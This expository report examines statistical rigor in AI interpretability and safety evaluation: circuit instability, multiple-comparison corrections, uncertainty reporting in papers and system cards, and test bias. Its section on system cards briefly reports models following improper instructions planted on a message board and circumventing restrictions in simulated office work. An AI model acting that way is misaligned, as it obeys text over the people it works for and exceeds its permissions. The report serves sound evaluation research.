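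All these comparisons hold the trained model fixed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training seeds for each of four small Pythia models, tracking attention heads that focus on the previous token, a basic ingredient of many circuits. These heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens in every model, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. A finding that models of this kind develop previous-token heads may therefore hold for a retrained model even if a list of specific heads does not.

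### Two analysts, one model

Researchers also have to choose how to score edges, how to corrupt prompts and where to set the cutoff. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines how much those choices affect a conclusion that a company might file in the technical documentation the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For seven such choices, Mahale took options from published software and ran every combination on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is.

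The plan, registered in advance, had 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One scoring option crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required standard, so 7,561 produced a statement. If n_c specifications give statement c, out of N in total, the probability that two random specifications disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1)/(N(N − 1))

Mahale found an F of 73.2%. The most common statement (41% of the total) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

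Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 18% of pairs matched a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. The Jaccard index of such a pair cannot exceed 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. This helps explain why the median index was only 0.04. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the search finds real information about the model.

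The advantage over random circuits is confined to small circuits, as these selected sizes show.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Large random circuits always yield the same statement because they touch every component, so they are a poor baseline above a few hundred edges. The discovered circuits of 10,000 edges also agree perfectly, which lowers the overall disagreement rate to 27.1%. For a circuit small enough to interpret, the chance that a second analyst would name different layers is closer to a half.

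The 7,561 specifications all use the same model and task, so for a claim about circuit discovery in general, the sample size is one. Mahale has planned a smaller replication on Pythia 160M. The 95% interval for the 27.1% runs from 25.5% to 28.6%, but it describes only this grid of specifications. The mix of specifications also affects the result, because 52% of those that produced a statement used the same evaluation metric, out of four. Comparing only specifications with the same metric lowers the original 73.2% to 59.4%.

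Analysts can use such disagreement by running the analysis under many settings and reporting how often each edge appears. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses these frequencies to separate a stable core of edges from those that depend on the settings and those that look like noise. The frequencies still depend on which settings the analyst includes.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Two circuits may look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In their copying task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. The researchers searched for circuits separately with words from each of four frequency bands and with a mixture, using three samples of prompts each time.

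Repeated circuit searches within one frequency band gave average Jaccard indices of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. Yet circuits found on one sample worked about as well on another sample's prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017. Edges that appeared for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

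Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training six small models to solve a task by two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task. The researchers conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that structural differences alone do not show that circuits use different mechanisms.

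If this held for Mahale's circuits, the conflicting statements would describe one mechanism in different ways. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have agreed on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the difference as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

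κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This may not contradict the conclusion of Bayat Makou and colleagues, because their own results suggest that it doesn't extend to circuits from different methods. They mostly used one search method, with settings chosen to give accurate circuits. In the four larger models, those circuits solved 88% to 96% of the prompts, while circuits of the same size from a version of edge attribution patching solved only 2% to 15%. Mahale used different methods and kept circuits of very different quality. The least accurate group was right on 51% of prompts, which is close to chance if the choice is between two names. Two circuits with random answers will have a kappa near zero whatever their mechanisms.

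Low accuracy does not fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even among Mahale's largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits do not clearly agree more than chance either. They agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, but circuits that are 88% to 96% accurate would agree on 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence that these circuits share a mechanism therefore comes mainly from their shared edges and the transfer between frequency bands. One could test for a common mechanism more directly by taking only accurate circuits of similar size from Mahale's grid and checking whether they, too, share a core that can do the task alone.

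## What happens when thousands of features, layers or capabilities are tested at once?

Some results will look significant by chance. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At the same level, a search through 16,000 irrelevant features would produce about 800 false positives. Standard corrections usually limit false positives, but in a safety test these are often less serious than missing a real problem.

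An uncorrected search is unreliable even when some features do respond to deception. Suppose 160 of the 16,000 features do, and the test has 80% power. The researcher would find 128 of them along with 792 false positives, so 86% of the discoveries would be false.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so m tests at a level of 0.05/m have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive, even if the tests are correlated. With 16,000 features, each p-value would have to be below about 0.000003, and many weak but real effects would not meet that threshold.

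Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal, which is to limit the expected share of reported findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ kq/m

where q is the target rate. The first k results count as discoveries. A cutoff at p_k would let through at most about m × p_k false positives, so their estimated share among the k discoveries is m × p_k/k, and the rule keeps this at or below q.

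Benjamini and Hochberg use the example of a trial with 15 comparisons between two heart attack treatments. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05, and the other six were above 0.3.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit for q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
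| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |

Bonferroni applies the first limit, 0.0033, to every test and accepts three results as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts those three and a fourth, the reduction in deaths. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a p-value above its own limit is still significant if a larger p-value is within its limit. For example, if two tests give p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, both are significant because 0.04 is within the second limit of 0.05, even though 0.03 is above the first limit of 0.025.

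The original proof assumes independent tests, but features tested on the same texts are correlated. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is enough for any kind of correlation. For 16,000 features, that makes the limits about ten times stricter.

Neither the Bonferroni nor the Benjamini–Hochberg correction can make up for a sample that is too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated small AI evaluations with pass-or-fail scores. The tests detected real effects 21% of the time with Bonferroni and 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg, and both produced fewer false positives than the 5% allowed.

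Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the chance of even one false positive when a single error would invalidate the overall conclusion. Someone screening thousands of features for further study can accept that 10% of those selected are false positives. That is too risky for a company building a lie detector on one of the selected features, because the false discovery rate doesn't identify which ones are false.

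### The best of many layers

Researchers often train a probe on every layer of a model and report the best probe. A Bonferroni correction is too strict here because neighbouring layers have similar activations. A better method is a permutation test on the maximum score. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the probes on all layers with the same shuffled labels, and records only the highest score. After repeating this many times, the researcher compares the best score from the real labels with the recorded scores.

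This works because, as Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains, the highest score stays below a cutoff only if every score does. If 95% of the shuffled maximums fall below the cutoff, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. Shuffling also preserves the correlations between layers.

Jalal-Kamali's probe for clarifying questions peaked at 86.6% on the best of 20 layers. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers would raise the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles allow from 0.005 to 0.10. If Jalal-Kamali had recorded the highest score across the layers in each shuffle, the same number of shuffles could have given 0.005. The peak would almost certainly pass that test, because even if chance scores had a standard deviation of 8 points around 50%, the best of 20 independent layers would exceed 72% only one time in 20.

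Passing this test shows that the best score isn't pure luck, but the score is still inflated. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,024 attention heads in the model Mistral-7B for ones where the differences between demographic groups match the differences in those groups' real survey answers. The search covered six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party. With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the pair. Chance correlations can be this high because each pair has only about 28 groups.

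The real maximums were higher than this for all six pairs. But when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 for age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race and religion. The p-value for race and religion was 0.0155, which accounts for the 1,024 heads. Also correcting for the six pairs would raise it to 0.093 under Bonferroni, but the result would still be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

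Corrections for multiple testing also magnify errors in the original p-values. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) assumes that cross-validation makes the standard deviation of chance AUROCs 1.4 times what the textbook formula gives. Ignoring this extra variation would raise the false positive rate of a one-sided 5% test to 12%. Across twenty independent tests with a Bonferroni correction, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37% instead of 5%.

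### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about multiple comparisons comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested 8,064 small cubes of the image, called voxels, for a response to the photographs. At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 8 significant voxels. They found 16, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to cluster. After either kind of correction, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed level of 25%.

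The salmon study's only message, as *Go Figure* points out, was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not make this correction.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that running many tests produces false positives in interpretability too. In a language model with random parameters, they found internal signals that correlated with whether a film review was positive. They expect a standard correction for multiple comparisons to remove those signals. The correction would not solve a harder problem, which is results that are far better than guessing but have nothing to do with what the model learned.

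Their remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks. They trained probes on each layer of BERT, an early language model, to recognise positive reviews, and did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random parameters. The probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the probes on the random models at any layer. As with feature labels, information about single words may explain why random networks do so well.

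However, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies on parts of speech, and Pythia-160M's final layers beat partly randomised versions at predicting the coordinates of places. A layer that fails the comparison may still contain the information, but the test gives no evidence that training put it there.

Comparing each layer of a model with random networks also requires a correction for multiple testing. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random network would avoid the need for the extra networks.

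Instead of randomising all the parameters, researchers can randomise one part of the network or use a partly trained version, and each comparison tests something different. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic stand-in for a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original but contains no additional information about the labels. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find features related to whether a film review is positive. A classifier receives every feature together with its knockoff, and each feature j gets the score

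W_j = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature is irrelevant, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so a score of −0.3 is as likely as +0.3. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are at or above t. The researcher picks the smallest cutoff t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences and 512 features of Pythia-70M, with a target q of 10%. The method selected 129 features, so at most 11 others had equally extreme negative scores.

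Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features carry no signal, but their signals may have been too weak to detect. Positive scores outnumbered the rest by 332 to 180, which suggests that at least about 150 features were relevant. The paper also reports that the selected features scored 5.4 times as high as the others, but this is not additional evidence because Enkhbayar selected them by that score.

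The 10% guarantee holds only if the knockoffs imitate the features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but sparse features are often exactly zero. One of the ten top-ranked features fired on only 5% of sentences, and a Gaussian knockoff can't reproduce that. The experiment also covered only one layer of a tiny model, with one random seed. It used the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would probably have excluded a feature for something rare.

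Testing features by disabling them can work where knockoffs fail. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tested 89 features of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task from the section on circuits. With a target of 5%, disabling features identified six that mattered, while Gaussian knockoffs identified none. Part of the reason may be the "1 +" in the knockoff formula. At this target, the rule can't select fewer than 20 features, so it returns nothing when only a few matter.

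### What discovery scores identify

A feature that passes every correction for multiple testing may still be useless for controlling a model. Researchers usually find features by scoring how their activity varies with the model's behaviour, then try to change that behaviour by strengthening or disabling them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these scores generally don't determine what effect changing a feature will have. For example, suppose two internal signals are always equal, but the model uses only the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, yet changing the first doesn't affect it.

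Guo and colleagues tested four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They selected features with a method that included a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For small changes, the typical effect of strengthening a feature was 3% to 5% of what a probe implied. When they disabled single features, the probe correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 17% to 35% of cases, with a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations, correctly predicted the direction in 91% to 97% of cases.

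The study covered one layer per model, and the gradient predictions became unreliable for very large changes. Guo and colleagues still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. The scores identify an association across ordinary prompts, so a claim about an intervention needs evidence from that intervention.

### Present somewhere or absent everywhere?

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make safety tests miss real dangers. Suppose a developer tests a model for 20 dangerous capabilities and presumes it is safe unless a result is significant. A one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only 37% power at the Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.25%, so the developer would miss a real danger 63% of the time instead of 20%. Restoring 80% power would take about 2.2 times as many test items. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction has the same threshold as Bonferroni for the smallest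 p-value, so it helps little if only one capability is dangerous.

What needs correcting depends on the claim. To show statistically that a danger is present somewhere, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that all 20 capabilities are absent. One significant result is enough for that, so the risk of a false alarm grows with every test, and a correction makes sense. (A harmful output that a red team can reproduce needs no correction, even if it took thousands of prompts to find.)

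To claim that none of the 20 capabilities is dangerous, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that at least one reaches the danger line. This requires all 20 tests to rule out danger, each with the null hypothesis that its capability reaches that line. Testing each capability at the 5% level is strict enough to control the risk of a false all-clear, without a correction for multiple testing. If one capability is dangerous, its own test will wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time, and the other 19 tests can't make a false all-clear more likely.

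Requiring a model to pass every test produces many false alarms. If a safe model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% takes about 2.5 times as many items per test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose corrections, including Bonferroni, for evaluating several capabilities at once. These are useful if a developer publishes a separate clearance for each capability and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. If 20 capabilities were tested and all were exactly at the danger line, uncorrected tests would wrongly clear at least one up to 64% of the time. With the danger line at 5%, Bonferroni raises the number of clean trials required per capability from 59 to 117. Here the correction protects against missed dangers by making safety claims harder to establish.

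*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, no matter how many tests a model passes.

### Undisclosed choices

Readers can correct only for the tests they know about. An evaluator has to choose the wording of the prompts, the model that judges the answers and the score threshold at which an answer counts as harmful. Five wordings, four judges and three thresholds give 60 versions of the same test.

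Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, whatever the wording. If a developer tries ten wordings on 200 new requests each and publishes only the lowest rate, that rate will average about 2.8%. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect. On 50 honest and 50 deceptive answers, a probe whose scores are unrelated to honesty would average 56% accuracy at its best threshold and reach at least 62% about 6% of the time.

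Evaluators can also bias results by changing a test while it runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that researchers who test explanations by intervening on a model may monitor the results as they arrive, or steer the test towards suspected failures. Readers can't tell from a single published number whether either happened.

Some papers disclose how they chose which layers to report. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the planned selection method picked unusually early layers for two probes, and those probes then did little better than chance on most tests. The researchers used later layers instead but published both sets of results. Moving one probe from layer 5 to layer 36 raised its score on one test from 0.505 to 0.956 but lowered it on another from 0.470 to 0.196.

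Another solution is to commit to one analysis in advance. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, specifies a single comparison beforehand, so it needs no correction across layers. Researchers who plan several analyses should correct for all of them, including any that return no valid result, as *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) does.

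## How often do published claims report their uncertainty?

The few existing counts suggest that most published claims do not report their uncertainty. In the largest count, 16% of papers on new language-model benchmarks used an uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. In the table, a dash means there appears to be no published count.

| Publications | Confidence intervals or significance tests | Corrections for multiple comparisons | Variation between seeds |
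|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark papers, 2018–2024 | 16.0% of 445 | – | – |
| System cards, spring 2025 | 1 of 3, for a virology test | – | – |
| Interpretability papers | – | – | – |

### Benchmark papers

The 16% figure comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched the titles and abstracts for language-model benchmarks, and screened the results with a small language model. Experts then read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

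The 95% Wilson interval is 13% to 20%, so the sampling error is modest, and coding errors may matter more. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. They probably agreed more about error bars, because it is easier to judge whether a paper has them than, say, whether a definition is contested.

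The 16% figure counts papers that reported intervals together with papers that ran statistical tests, and it doesn't measure whether they used statistics well. It also may not hold for safety research. Only about 36 of the 445 papers measured alignment, and if 6 of those had used statistics, the confidence interval for the share of alignment papers that do so would run from 8% to 32%.

BetterBench, a 2024 assessment of 24 AI benchmarks, found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results. According to *evalci* (2026), a 2018 survey found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests in language-processing papers.

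A newer count is higher, but it covers a narrow field outside safety. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) examined 27 papers that evaluate one new class of model and found that 15 of them (56%) gave intervals or significance tests for their headline results. The interval for that share is 37% to 72%, and 27 papers are too few to establish a trend.

The same review found at least seven papers in which the design, metric or threshold changed after the model was evaluated. In one, a series of changes to the model's input raised the main correlation from 0.576 to 0.797. An ordinary confidence interval around 0.797 would not account for the search that produced that value.

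### What a "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist means

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has an author checklist that includes a question on whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification.

Under the guidelines reproduced in *ARA* (2026), authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also explain what source of variation the error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or standard error.

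A "yes" is weak evidence because it covers very different practices. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, answers "yes" and explains that it gives exact counts "rather than error bars". The analysis regraded existing results by fixed rules, so repeating it would give the same numbers. But those results are still a sample, and others might have led to a different conclusion. Trott answered "yes", explaining that the paper reports statistics "where relevant", so readers have to check which results have them.

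Even a number with a ± sign can be ambiguous. Suppose a paper reports an average accuracy of 80 ± 1 across training seeds. The table shows the 95% interval for the true average, assuming normally distributed results.

| Meaning of "± 1" | 95% interval with five seeds | 95% interval with two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by n − 1 | ±1.2 | ±9.0 |
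| Standard deviation, dividing by n | ±1.4 | ±12.7 |
| Standard error | ±2.8 | ±12.7 |

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports its uncertainty well. It states in its checklist that every ± is a standard deviation across seeds, calculated by dividing by n, and it labels the results of a two-seed experiment as descriptive. If a reader mistook that experiment's error bars for 95% intervals, they would be almost 13 times too narrow.

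Authors also decide for themselves whether error bars apply to their results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019, authors judged error bars not applicable for 36% of submissions, though for 87% they saw value in clearly defining their metrics and statistics. For many of the questions, submissions with a "yes" answer had a higher acceptance rate. Better papers may do more of what the checklist asks, but the pattern also gives authors a reason to answer "yes". Reviewers said "yes" 34% of the time when asked whether the answers had helped them evaluate a submission.

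Automated checking may not solve the problem. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial in which a language model reviewed authors' answers. In one example, the model treated the authors' own statement that certain figures had error bars as a sign that they had followed the guidelines.

*SHARP* (2025), a paper on generating practice problems for reasoning models, acknowledges that its main results have no error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests.

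### Interpretability, seeds and corrections

Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom publish uncertainty estimates or stability analyses for circuits, but they give no figure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, discusses features that change with the random seed, and proposes a framework for evaluating claims. Because its purpose is to survey methods, it does not tally the statistics in published papers.

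Several audits have counted things other than whether claims report their uncertainty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the causal wording of claims with the evidence for them. In 16 papers on circuits, an average of 64% of claims had a gap between wording and evidence. A language model did most of the coding, and the paper warns against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. *Position* (2026) checked whether ten interpretability papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims.

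*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scored eight influential alignment papers, only two of which were on red-teaming or safety evaluation. The papers were not a random sample, because the purpose was to try out the scoring system, and one author did most of the scoring. None of these audits can substitute for a count of how many papers report error bars, because a paper can word its causal claims carefully and still base them on a single random seed.

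There also seems to be no count of how many AI papers correct for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues made such a count for brain imaging and found that about a quarter of papers did not correct for them. A simple count of corrections in AI papers would be hard to interpret, because some claims don't need a correction.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether a "teacher" model can pass a trait, such as a particular preference, to a "student" model through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. The paper gives 95% intervals across five seeds and states that it does not correct for testing many preferences. Because it claims that traits pass between models broadly, each preference serves as a replication. A few intervals could exclude zero by chance, so a reader could not safely call the result for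 any one preference significant. If most of the intervals excluded zero, that would be strong evidence for the general claim.

The paper also reports that its five seeds vary the student's initial adapter weights and the order of the training data. All five students learn from the same teacher-generated dataset, so the intervals don't include variation from generating the data.

Asiaee recommends that researchers who search many components or circuits publish both the uncorrected estimates and Bonferroni-corrected intervals. Readers could then see how much of a result's apparent certainty comes from not correcting for the search.

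### System cards

Reed and colleagues used a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, but unlike the other two, it left out the main point of comparison, the scores of human experts.

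None of the three companies stated concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know which combinations of results would have changed the overall conclusion.

Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, and the companies had a chance to object. The sample was small and probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and some other companies had published no report on their flagship models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek R1.

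In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur reports a preliminary check of nine disclosures. Only one result for a yes-or-no harm rate came with both an exact numerator and denominator, presumably the Claude 2 result discussed earlier. None of the documents gave the information about related trials that a reader would need to calculate an effective sample size. Eight date from 2023 or 2024 and the other from May 2025, so the count is weak evidence about current practice.

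Three more recent system cards show some progress, but three documents can't show how common it is. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives 95% intervals for the virology test, which it had not done for Claude Opus 4. It bootstrapped them "across all trials", but the description of the test doesn't give the number of trials or explain whether the resampling covered the questions or, as in SHADE-Arena, only the runs. The text gives no interval for the long virology tasks, where an interval would have been especially useful because one of the two scores was very close to the threshold.

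OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals in its table of results for fixed jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. OpenAI says a worse score on one image evaluation is not statistically significant but doesn't name the statistical test. A table of harmful mistakes in simulated office work gives percentages without intervals or the number of attempts.

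That table has several rates of 0.0%, and their upper bounds depend on the missing denominator. The other entries give a rough idea of its size. For circumventing restrictions, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 0.2%. A rate that rounds to 0.2% must be below 0.25%, which requires more than 400 attempts. If Astra also had at least 400 independent attempts, its upper bound would be about 0.75% by the rule of three.

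OpenAI warns that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model will behave well elsewhere, and it expanded this warning six days after publication. Some of the missing confidence intervals are unimportant. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions on a message board in 52% of samples and Astra did so in none. If the test was reasonably large, no plausible margin of error would erase that difference.

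Google DeepMind spreads its information over several documents, so an interval missing from a model card may have been published elsewhere. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the company's approach to evaluating content safety. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the model cards only summarise its safety evaluations, and the full results are in separate reports.

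Reporting more confidence intervals may not make the final conclusions more precise. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, argues that the company's tests for its higher biology threshold and for automated research have drifted towards "vibe checks" because models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. Confidence intervals for test scores can't describe the uncertainty in a judgement that a model lacks good scientific taste.

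### Why authors and developers leave it out

Cost is a good reason not to retrain a large model with several seeds, but a weaker one for small models. The subliminal-learning replication took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards for roughly 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed, or less than half an hour each. A developer that has a score already has the data to calculate a basic confidence interval, so cost does not justify leaving it out. Kaur makes this point about upper bounds for tests without failures. *evalci* presents free software that calculates intervals and corrected comparisons from a table of item-by-item results, without specialised hardware.

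The need for secrecy explains the omission of some test details, but it is a weak explanation for omitting sample sizes. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold example questions because the questions could reveal sensitive information or end up in training data. Details of how a developer drew out a model's full ability could help attackers or competitors. But an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that a test had 322 questions, each run five times.

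A model's report can come out well after the model does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson called the documentation "forthcoming" on 2 April, but it had still not appeared a week later (Fortune, 2025). The version that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June. It included labelled intervals for the virology test, but it was too late for people deciding whether to use the model at launch.

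Time pressure can also limit the number of runs, but calculating an interval from finished runs takes seconds. Developers can also add missing statistics later. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in the month after publishing it, partly to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

Habit may be the simplest explanation. *evalci* argues that researchers have largely treated test scores as exact measurements instead of estimates. This is consistent with the 36% of NeurIPS submissions whose authors considered error bars not applicable, although some of those papers may have been purely theoretical. Developers may also prefer not to draw attention to how uncertain a favourable result is, but we can't tell from the published documents whether they omitted the uncertainty for that reason or out of habit.

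## Which errors does a larger sample leave untouched?

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, which is error that pushes every result in the same direction. If a test's scores are on average b points away from the quantity of interest, the expected squared error is

b² + p(1 − p)/n

and only the second term shrinks as the number of items n grows. Suppose a model's true score is 50%, but a flaw in the test lowers it by five points. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contains the true score about 83% of the time. With 1,000 items it does so about 11% of the time, and with 3,000 almost never, because the interval tightens around the wrong value. Several common flaws cause biases of five points or more, so there is a good case that sampling error is the smaller problem.

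### One virology test in two formats

OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model picks one answer per question. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct statement. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

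With 322 questions, the interval around 59% is 54% to 64%, and neither of the later scores is in it. Ten thousand questions in the easier format would only have confirmed the tie. The nine-point gap in the harder format is probably real, since chance would produce one that large about 2% of the time. (OpenAI used an early version of the question set, which may explain part of the drop from 59%. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out.)

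The harder format can magnify small differences in knowledge. If a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets the whole question right 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At 81% per statement, that falls to 35%.

The better format doesn't guarantee a better sample. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this format but leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images. With the remaining 107, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

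### Weak elicitation

A test understates a model's ability if the evaluator doesn't give the model enough time or the right tools. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes an extreme case with school mathematics problems. When answers were limited to 192 tokens, a model scored 1% before fine-tuning and 14% after. When the limit was 768 tokens, it scored 24% before and 14.5% after. The original model had been running out of space at the lower limit. The scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the test had 200 problems. If so, the 13-point gain and the 9.5-point loss are both statistically significant.

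Tight token limits may lower the scores of stronger models more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt instead of the usual 64,000. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including in cybersecurity, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A developer that keeps its budget fixed could understate progress more with each new model.

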